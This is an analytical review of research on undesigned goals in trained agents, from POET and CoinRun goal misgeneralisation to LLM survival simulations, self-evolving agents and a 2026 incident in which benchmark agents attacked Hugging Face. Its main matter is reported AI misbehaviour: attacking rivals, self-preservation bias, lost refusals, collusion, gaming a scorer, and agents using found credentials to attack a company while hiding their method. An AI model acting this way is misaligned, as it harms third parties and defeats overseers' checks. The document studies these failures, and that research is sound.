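The hide-and-seek generator arranged walls and boxes at random, regardless of how well the agents were playing. POET, an algorithm that pairs agents with obstacle courses, adjusts the courses' difficulty as the agents learn. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) started it with a single flat course and an untrained two-legged walker. As POET adds mutated courses, each walker trains on its own course, and another walker can replace it only by doing better on that course.

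In POET, a course can produce new ones once its walker scores at least 200. The walker solves the course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230. Mutation changes the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, or the roughness of the ground. To avoid courses that are too hard or too easy, POET keeps a new one only if the walker initially scores between 50 and 300 on it. It also gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.

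Every walker on every course has the same reward, mainly for moving forward, with small penalties for tilting its body and straining its motors. A walker that falls loses 100 points, and its run ends. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on each of three hard courses that POET had produced, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and then stand still in front of a difficult obstacle until time ran out.

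The reward is enough to explain these walkers' behaviour, though an observer might describe them as afraid of gaps. Suppose clearing a gap would earn another 25 points. Jumping increases the expected reward only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time, because at 80% the expected gain of 0.8 × 25 equals the expected loss of 0.2 × 100. A walker that never jumps cannot learn to jump that reliably. POET's walkers solved the same courses after learning on others.

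POET produces many different courses and skills but assigns only one goal. Wang and colleagues argue that truly open-ended systems will eventually have to change the reward function too. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, adds that the original demonstration struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

### Generated goals

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, varied the goals as well. Their system, XLand, generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. A task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. As in POET, the system changes the training tasks based on the agents' performance.

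XLand builds goals from about 200 simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere, holding a yellow cube or not being seen by an opponent. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to see an opponent who is not holding the yellow one. A player receives a reward of 1 at each step when its goal is satisfied. If each goal has three alternatives of three conditions each, there are more than $10^{18}$ possible goals and more than $10^{37}$ games for two players.

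An overseer who checked a million goals every second would need over 30,000 years to check all $10^{18}$ goals. But assigned goals can refer only to the 200 conditions, which the overseer could read in an afternoon.

Each agent sees a description of its goal, so it can learn to pursue whatever the description specifies. Some simpler habits, such as always going to yellow spheres, would do well when the goal mentioned them but badly in most other games. The trained agents earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag that they had not trained on.

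Some habits survived because they helped with many goals. Stooke and colleagues report that agents tagged another player holding an object relevant to their own goal, whatever that player intended to do with it. Tagging removes a player from the world for three seconds, so an agent could interrupt a partner who was bringing the object to the right place. Agents in XLand cannot see one another's goals, which may be why such a crude rule worked well enough. Tagging looks like an instrumental strategy that the agents applied too widely.

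Varied training therefore removes a coincidence only if the generator breaks it. The foragers described earlier learned to head for blue rocks because there was always water beside them. If a generator places the rocks at random but always puts the water on low ground, heading for blue rocks no longer works, but a forager that goes downhill does as well as one that looks for water. Millions of such worlds would not distinguish these two foragers, because low ground and water coincide in all of them.

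### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of this problem used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. A program generates the levels, but the character always starts on the far left and the coin is always on the far right.

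Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same behaviour, and the agents had learned something closer to "go right".

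The agents may not have ignored the coin completely, since they missed it less often than the researchers estimated for an agent that could not see it. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that a small advantage of this kind could instead arise because the trained agent had become better at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

The agents could also have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, since the coin had always been next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall at the end permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went through to the other side.

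The agent's value function, its learned estimate of future reward, implied a different goal. It was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The agent therefore had two mistaken versions of the goal, and an overseer who examined only the value function would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues ran three similar experiments in other games. In each, the reward was correct and the agent remained competent, but the test separated features that had appeared together in training.

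| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow diagonal line as the target | Red line and yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
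| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Keys and Chests provides the kind of test that hide-and-seek lacked. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key, so collecting keys began as a means to that reward. When the agent was tested, half the keys were useless, but it went out of its way to collect them all. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed those it had already collected. An agent can therefore keep pursuing a means that no longer serves the original end. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests.

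### Telling a wrong goal from a failure

An agent that bumps into walls in a new maze also gets a low score, but it isn't competently pursuing anything. To distinguish the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, $\tau$. The first is that the agent is trying to maximise some reward function $R$. The second is that it is a "device" $d$, which follows a fixed rule without optimising anything. The probability of the path under each explanation is

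$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the weight given in advance to each possible reward function or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent scores poorly in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

They tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. A path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be was about 8 million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. A path that wandered at random after the starting point changed was about 20 times as probable under the device explanation as under the agent explanation.

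The method is hard to use on anything much larger because it needs a sensible weight for every goal an agent might have, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Langosco and colleagues add that systems of several agents are hard to classify as either agents or devices, which limits the method's value for studying populations.

### Whether more variety cures the problem

The 100,000 training levels differed in their layout and obstacles, which taught the agents to handle new levels. But the coin was at the end of every level, so the training did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues consider varied training a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, because agents trained on too few situations tend to memorise actions and fail elsewhere. A system that generates endless new environments can therefore make agents skilled enough to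 pursue a wrong goal effectively.

Varying the coin's position during training helped a great deal, even when the variation was modest. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more randomisation helped further. This is encouraging, since an agent that always ran right would have missed the reward in no more than about one training level in 50. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

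The agents in the cheese maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged that region in successive experiments. Performance improved, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner itself. The same amount of variety may therefore correct one agent's goal but not another's.

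In the maze with a line, varying the location could not have solved the problem, because the yellow line was already in a random place in every training maze. Training still left it ambiguous whether the goal was the line's colour or its shape. A designer who noticed this could add yellow gems that gave no reward. But a complex world may have thousands of pairs of features that always appear together in training, and the designer would have to notice each one.

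Another approach is to let agents keep learning after the environment changes. *CoinRun* reports that an agent trained with a method called ACE learned the correct goal by continuing to train on the new levels without reward information. In an open-ended system, new environments keep appearing, so agents would have to repeat this adjustment many times, and an overseer would need to check what they had learned each time.

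These results come from small games in which researchers knew which feature to vary and could measure the effect. They show that variety can correct particular cases of goal misgeneralisation. They are much weaker evidence that a generator will separate the intended goal from its likely substitutes when it was never designed to.

### Language models as opponents and task-setters

Language-model agents are now trained in the same ways. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and groups systems by what their designers allow to change. In the first group, which includes hide-and-seek, only the agents change, by adapting to one another. In the second, the tasks, the feedback or the world can change too. In the third, which is still emerging, systems can revise the process that produces the changes.

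SPAG, one system in the survey, trains two agents on a word game in which one tries to make the other say a secret word, and the other tries to guess the word first. Several systems use self-play for safety. An attacker writes prompts meant to make a model misbehave, and a defender learns to refuse them. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. Attacking is a designed goal in these systems, but a model that learns both roles has to recognise when each applies, much as an XLand agent has to read its goal.

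Other systems pair a challenger, which writes tasks, with a solver, which learns from attempting them. Some challengers adjust difficulty to the solver's success rate, as POET does with its obstacle courses, and others turn the solver's failures into new tasks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration* that people still design the roles and the procedure that connects them.

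*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model more of this work. The system, built at Alibaba, starts in a software environment with no tasks or rewards. The model first explores widely, then follows promising paths in more depth. It then writes tasks based on what it found, using the successful path for each as a reference solution. Another agent replays the path to check that the task is possible. The system then trains on these tasks with rewards it generates itself.

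People still choose the environment, the training procedure and the purpose, which is to perform well on tasks that users will later set. The system also receives preferences about the difficulty and style of the tasks, and a profile of the environment that lists its objects and what the agent can do with them. The generated rewards stand in for the unknown rewards of the users' tasks.

This arrangement could leave in place coincidences that a person would have noticed. For example, if all the exploration takes place on a test account with permission to do anything, every generated task can be solved without asking for permission, and an agent could learn to proceed without asking. More tasks from the same source wouldn't help, just as more CoinRun levels didn't help while the coin stayed on the right. Whether such training also weakens safety behaviour that a model already has is a separate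 question.

Zhang and colleagues call most existing self-evolution "largely an illusion" because it stops without rewards and instructions from people. They trained agents to explore an unfamiliar website before receiving any task and to write notes about it for later use. The exploration needs no reward once training is over. During training, however, the reward for a set of notes $\mathcal{K}$ was

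$$R(\mathcal{K}) = \text{Success}(\mathcal{T}_E \mid \mathcal{K}) - \text{Success}(\mathcal{T}_E \mid \varnothing),$$

the improvement in the agent's success rate on a website's questions, $\mathcal{T}_E$, when it had the notes. If an agent answered 8 of 30 questions without notes and 14 with them, the notes would earn 0.2. People supplied 600 questions with known answers about 20 websites, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided the first examples of good exploration.

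Training raised the success rate of one model, Qwen3-30B, from 22% to 41% on one set of questions about websites and from 41% to 57% on another. When the researchers only prompted the same model to explore, without the training, its notes brought no improvement, and the success rates were about 20% and 41%. The agent's apparently spontaneous curiosity therefore comes mostly from the reward that people chose. In this report's terms, exploring is a designed behaviour, although an agent trained this way might continue to explore when it has no use for what it finds. None of the study's four research questions covers that possibility.

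In *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, Robol and Giorgini (2026) come closest to letting an agent choose its own goals. Their prototype kept explicit records of its beliefs, goals and plans. It began with a few basic commands and a written description of a simulated world it shared with other agents, but no goals. When it perceived something it could not handle with its existing knowledge and goals, a language model proposed new goals and wrote code to pursue them. The prototype kept behaviours that succeeded in the world and discarded the others.

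Those goals are better candidates for undesigned goals than fort-building or the exploration of websites, because nobody wrote them down. But people wrote the description of the world, chose the commands and the language model, and decided when the prototype should look for new goals and how it should test the results. A description of a world can also strongly suggest what to do in it, as the prompt for Habitats did when it mentioned running backwards. Robol and Giorgini's short paper gives neither success rates nor a list of the goals, so readers cannot judge how far the goals departed from what the description implied. The paper reports that the prototype had trouble passing on useful behaviour and became less robust as the environment grew more complex.

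## Experiments with self-evolving and interacting language-model agents

Robol and Giorgini's prototype began without goals, but the language model that proposed its goals had been trained on human writing. Language-model agents therefore differ from Kanagawa and Doya's foragers, which had almost nothing to pursue at first. Human writing is full of people and animals that fight to stay alive, keep promises, cheat and bear grudges. When an agent built on a language model protects itself, that behaviour may have evolved in the population or come from the model's training text.

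A goal that a model recalls from its training text can still be undesigned, but the open-ended process did not create it, so we learn little from it about what such processes create. Timing helps to distinguish recalled goals from evolved ones. A recalled goal should appear in the first round, before selection or experience has had any effect, while an evolved one should be rare at first and then spread.

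### Survival behaviour in a simulated world

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) places language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents that compete for resources. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and reaching an energy source adds 50. Agents can send messages, share energy, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. An agent dies when its energy runs out. The prompt describes these rules but gives the agents no goal.

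The agents gathered energy even when alone. One built on GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although it could have used at most 400 by moving at every step. In a world with plenty of energy, agents built on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially.

In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. They also ran it with one extra sentence in the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, either by a safe route or across poison that the prompt described as deadly.

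| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared energy | Followed treasure instruction, safe route | Followed treasure instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
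| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models showed some form of survival-oriented behaviour. But the models differed greatly. Five of the eight never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away when it had almost none. The rates are also less precise than they look, because all are multiples of a sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials in each condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of its six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

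### Whether the agents were acting out a familiar story

Masumori and Ikegami's prompt told agents that they would "die" without energy and could "attack and kill" others. It also asked for their "thoughts and feelings", but gave them no other task. A person given the same prompt would probably assume that the goal was to survive, and a model trained to continue human text may do the same. The researchers tried milder wording for attacks, such as "attack and eliminate", and saw similar behaviour. But this test varied only the wording for attacks, so it cannot show how much the mention of dying mattered.

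Their explanation is that models absorb reasoning about survival from the human writing they are trained on, which is full of it. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes all the behaviour in its survival simulation to the model's original training, which it calls "genetic memory". In that simulation, attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents could die, even under moderate pressure, and disappeared when every agent survived and competed only to reproduce.

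Evolution within the Sugarscape world is an unlikely explanation, because selection requires inherited differences and Masumori and Ikegami describe none between agents running on the same model. Agents were born and died over as many as 1,000 steps, but they all had the same system prompt.

It is harder to tell whether the models had absorbed a goal of surviving or were only playing a part. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because the model attacked less when told that it was in a game. However, a model that was only playing a part would also behave differently if the prompt changed. The treasure test is ambiguous too, because a dead agent cannot collect treasure. Even the models that always followed the instruction made only about half as much progress through the poison as on the safe route. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*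 (2026) argues that behaviour like this can be a side effect of pursuing an ordinary task, without any will to continue existing. In that case, avoiding the poison would be a means of collecting the treasure.

An agent with control of a real power supply could do the same damage whether it wanted to survive or was imitating a character who did. But an overseer would need to know which it was to predict what the agent would do next. An imitating agent's behavior should change when the wording changes, whereas an agent with a survival goal should keep protecting itself under many descriptions and find new ways to do so. On the present evidence, imitation of a familiar character explains the results at least as well as a survival goal does.

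In other studies, it is even harder to tell whether a goal was undesigned. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tells each agent in its prompt that its "primary goal is to survive", so survival is a designed goal. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks models for the "superficial thoughts" they would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" they would hide, which comes close to requesting a story about a secretive machine.

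*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a better comparison by giving a model the same performance figures twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. If the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second, its role has changed its answer. Models did this most often when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2%. The figures can't explain the change because they are the same in both roles, but a model might still be imitating how people argue for their own jobs.

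### How self-improvement can weaken safety

In the Sugarscape study, the agents' underlying models stayed the same. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that revise parts of themselves as they work. They describe an agent by four parts, $\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$, which are its language model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order in which it uses them). After a task, an update rule $f$ changes one or more parts:

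$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r),$$

where $\tau$ is the record of what the agent did and $r$ is the feedback. Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for any case where such updates lead to undesirable or harmful results. They tested each part separately.

In one system, Absolute-Zero, a language model writes coding tasks and trains on its own attempts to solve them. Every version tested was less safe after this training. In a repeat of the training that lasted 200 steps, with two models tested every 10 steps, safety declined gradually. Safety declined even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

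**Memory.** A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The memories favoured actions that had earned good feedback in the past but did not suit the new case. In one case, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven models, agents with these memories acted against the interests of users or their employer in 71.8% of cases on average, while agents without memories never did.

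**Tools.** In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. Agents also had to decide whether to adopt public software into which Shao and colleagues had inserted malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time, but its refusal rate rose to 69% when it was told to check whether the software was safe. Both tests show carelessness, but without an earlier measurement they do not show that the agents had become more careless.

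An automatic search spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for solving coding problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The chosen workflow, which looks harmless, produces three answers independently and then combines them or picks the best. Its final step tended to prefer detailed answers, and refusals contain little detail. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time (0.363³). That is close to the measured 5.6%, so most of the drop could have happened without the individual attempts becoming less cautious.

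### How experience and imitation change behaviour

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines changes in behavior that come only from what an agent reads about past rounds. The agents' weights stay fixed during the experiment, but each new prompt includes a record of earlier decisions and rewards.

In their first experiment, Han and colleagues had an agent solve mathematics problems either by reasoning alone or with a coding tool. The agent lost 0.2 units for reasoning alone and 0.7 for using the tool. It earned 1.2 units for a correct answer to a simple problem and 5 for a complex one. Han and colleagues first trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool where appropriate. They then gave the agents more and more experience of simple problems and tested them on complex ones.

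One version had been trained with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its tool use on complex problems fell from 59.2% to 28.7% over five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 49.0%. Tool use in a version trained with GRPO, which rewards answers directly, fell from 57.3% to 17.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

Han and colleagues describe this as drift towards self-interested behaviour, but the agents were harming their own interests. On the published figures, the DPO version's average earnings from a complex problem fell from about 2.6 units to 2.1, because it lost more from wrong answers than it saved on tools. A new goal of earning more would not explain this drop. The agent had learned from simple problems that tools were a waste, and it applied that lesson to complex problems, where it was false.

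The second experiment was about imitation. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. If at least $t$ of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if fewer did, it shrank by 20%. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and their results.

Colluding benefits an agent on average only if it succeeds more than half the time. Suppose success requires four colluders, and each of an agent's seven companions colludes with probability 35.7%. At least three of them will collude about 48% of the time, so an agent that joins them loses slightly on average. If the companions' probability rises to 50%, the chance of success rises to 77%. A small change in what agents expect of each other can therefore change whether the whole group colludes.

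The agents behaved much like this. When success required two or four colluders, collusion spread over the three rounds. When it required six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion, which often fell almost to zero. In one published run with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight. Two agents that had not colluded in the first round did so after seeing the result.

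However, much of this behaviour was present from the start. With a threshold of four, the untrained model's initial collusion rate was 76.8%. Training against collusion reduced this initial rate to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but the effect partly wore off as the agents gained experience. Agents in the published run described their choice as whether to share or keep information, so they may not have seen colluding as misconduct.

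A third experiment was more encouraging because training kept its effect as agents gained experience. Han and colleagues had agents bargain over a number that some were assigned to raise and others to lower, and counted how often agents moved against their assigned role. Agents trained with DPO to keep to their roles did so consistently over six rounds, while untrained agents moved against theirs increasingly often.

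### Losing a restraint and gaining a goal

Most of the changes that Shao, Han and their colleagues measured were losses of restraint rather than new harmful goals. The coding agent that produced harmful programs was still doing what the request asked, but it refused less often. An agent that adopts infected software is not trying to become infected. Losing a restraint may cause as much harm as gaining a bad goal, but it does not give an agent a reason to seek out harm or resist correction.

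Where only the memory changed, the original model is still intact, so deleting the memory should restore the original behaviour. Shao and colleagues found that even reminding the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, brought its refusal rate back up from 54.4% to 66.9%. Retraining a model that had trained itself into unsafe behaviour was less successful, raising its safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

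The agents' collusion does not require a new goal either. An agent that had always wanted to increase its capital would hold back while it expected others to hold back, then join in once it had seen others collude successfully, because its expectations had changed.

Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent comes closer to having a new goal. It dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before then, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings and became much less safe. Like the imaginary company's assistants that sought thanks, it may have learned to pursue approval for its own sake.

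The agent may also have learned only a fixed rule to give refunds. If customers began to give low ratings after refunds and high ratings after clear explanations, an agent pursuing high ratings would switch to explanations, while one following a fixed rule would keep giving refunds.

### Selection without awareness

The agents in those studies changed through training or experience, and none left copies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added selection. Each population had 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. For 25 rounds, the agents multiplied and subtracted five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer.

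In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, with no penalty for errors. Bankrupt agents disappeared, and the language model wrote each replacement's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan their behavior around the rule.

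Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a third condition with no buying or selling. In each round, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of randomly chosen ones. This condition shows what repeated rewriting does without selection. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
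| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The collapse to 10% is the clearest case of selection changing language-model agents in an undesigned way. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round, so selection favoured prompts that discouraged written working. The model made more mistakes without written working, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Prompts in the final rounds included "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

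The inaccuracy was not a goal, because no agent was trying to be wrong. It resembles the slowness of the imaginary foragers, which spread because it saved energy. The instruction to stay silent is a better candidate for an undesigned goal, since selection kept it and no person wrote it. Anyone can also inspect it by reading the prompt. But the market charged for tokens, so its designers were partly selecting for agents that saved them.

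The comparison with random removal matters for the favourable result too, because without it readers would have credited the entire improvement to the market. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market that fined errors and by 29 under random removal, which involves no selection. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model may tend to write more careful prompts whenever it is asked to vary them.

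### Cooperation and shared norms

Selection and repeated contact can also produce cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a game about giving to others over ten generations. The half that did better in each generation survived and gave advice to the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5, and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The rules were the same for all three, so the outcome depended heavily on the underlying model.

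*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a longer-lasting society. Its agents gather energy on a grid, have limited lifespans, and pass slightly altered personality traits to their offspring. They can also leave written notes that outlive them, which others can read, edit or destroy. The study reports cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at government. In one run, notes about early meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to an agreed procedure for sharing energy and a detailed plan. Agents also left path markers that others later used to find their way and gather food.

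Agents also came into conflict. Within the first few steps, two agents repeatedly stole energy from each other, after which one left and the other kept watch. Notes written much later in a run included an order for all agents to report to a "command hub", calls for independence, and a threat to destroy unauthorised collaboration.

The notes let useful ideas accumulate over many generations, which is strong evidence that a population can develop organisation its designers did not specify. It is much weaker evidence of new goals, because rotas, mandates and freedom manifestos are all familiar from human history. A language model also interpreted the logs, using categories the researchers had developed from earlier runs, and it may have been biased towards finding familiar human institutions in them.

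Smaller studies also find a mixture of cooperative and self-serving behavior. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents stop operating when they use up their tokens, and each day they recommend actions to one another. The recommendations helped them coordinate, but when agents were competing, they sometimes used them for their own benefit. *SCARCE* (2026) looks for reciprocity, reputation and coalitions among coding agents that have separate objectives and compete for computing resources.

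Agents may all cooperate without having a norm, if each would have cooperated regardless of the others. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) examines this problem in a game where players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. In every round, each agent privately reports what it expects the others to do and what it thinks they expect of it. These reports are also generated text, and the study does not treat them as human-like mental states. But if contributions change when experimenters alter those expectations, there is better reason to think the agents are following a norm.

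### What a convincing experiment would need

To show that a population of language-model agents had developed its own goal, researchers would need to rule out that the goal came from the prompt, the base model, an individual agent or the process that writes new variants.

Neutral wording would solve part of the problem. Experimenters could write in the Sugarscape prompt that a process receives no further turns when its counter reaches zero, without mentioning energy, death or killing. A capable model might still recognise the situation, so it would be best to describe the same rules in several ways and look for behaviour that appears under every description. None of the descriptions should include questions about feelings or hidden thoughts.

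Experiments also need several base models, since Claude and GPT-4o produced opposite results in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. Pilgrim and colleagues used only one. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) assigned groups of agents roles based on seven historical governments. Groups modelled on Tang dynasty China completed the most tasks with one model (88.2%) and the fewest with another (27.2%).

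Fei and colleagues also tested an agent working alone, which did worse than all seven groups with the first model but better than five of them with the second. They studied performance, but the same comparison would help show whether a goal arises from interaction within a group. If a single agent with the same prompt hoards energy for as long as a group does, there is no reason to attribute the hoarding to the group.

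A comparison without selection should keep everything else the same, including the rewriting of prompts, because the instruction to produce variations can itself push them in one direction. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examined this by having a language model rewrite small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change, with 50 wordings of the instruction. Pilgrim and colleagues used a single wording, which they had adjusted in a pilot study.

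Even a trait that passed all these comparisons could be a fixed habit, like the imaginary assistants' compliments, so researchers would still need to block it and watch what the agents did next. In the market that charged for tokens, for example, they could require every answer to include its working. Agents that had acquired the goal of saving tokens should then look for the shortest working that would be accepted, while agents that were only following an instruction to be silent should have no such reason to shorten it.

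## Observations of agent populations in use

Agents also run into obstacles outside controlled experiments, where nobody is deliberately blocking their usual behaviour to see what they do next. In July 2026 this happened to a large group of agents at OpenAI, and their response has become the best-documented case of many agents acting together in a way that nobody had planned. Other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and from individual agents whose written instructions changed while they were running.

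None of these groups is known to have made copies of its more successful members. They therefore provide some evidence of what agents pursue when they meet in large numbers, but little evidence of how selection would change those goals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Under the instructions, each agent could use only one specified weakness and would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the permitted way, so many agents had an impossible task.

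METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

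Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking into anything. But they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for using the wrong method, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the following afternoon, about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

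### Why the attack points back to the assigned task

METR used an AI system to label the reasons for joining that appeared in 100 agents' written reasoning. Almost all (97) wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts at such tasks. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and notes that the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

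Both motives stem from ExploitGym. Knowing how a benchmark is scored is useful to an agent mainly because it helps the agent pass, so the attack looks like an instrumental strategy. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the benchmark's target programs. It seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents found no connection, as we would expect if the attack was only a means to an end. However, its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

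The agents' mistake about the scorer is better evidence. They believed that the hidden text alone would not earn a pass, so they kept working for days after they had it. OpenAI had not set up any check of how agents obtained the text, so the agents could have passed by submitting it. An agent that wanted only to find the text would have stopped after finding it.

But passing the test is not quite the goal OpenAI assigned. An agent whose goal was to follow the instructions would have reported that its task was impossible. In an early statement cited by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions are accurate if the agents still aimed to pass but dropped the restrictions on how to do it.

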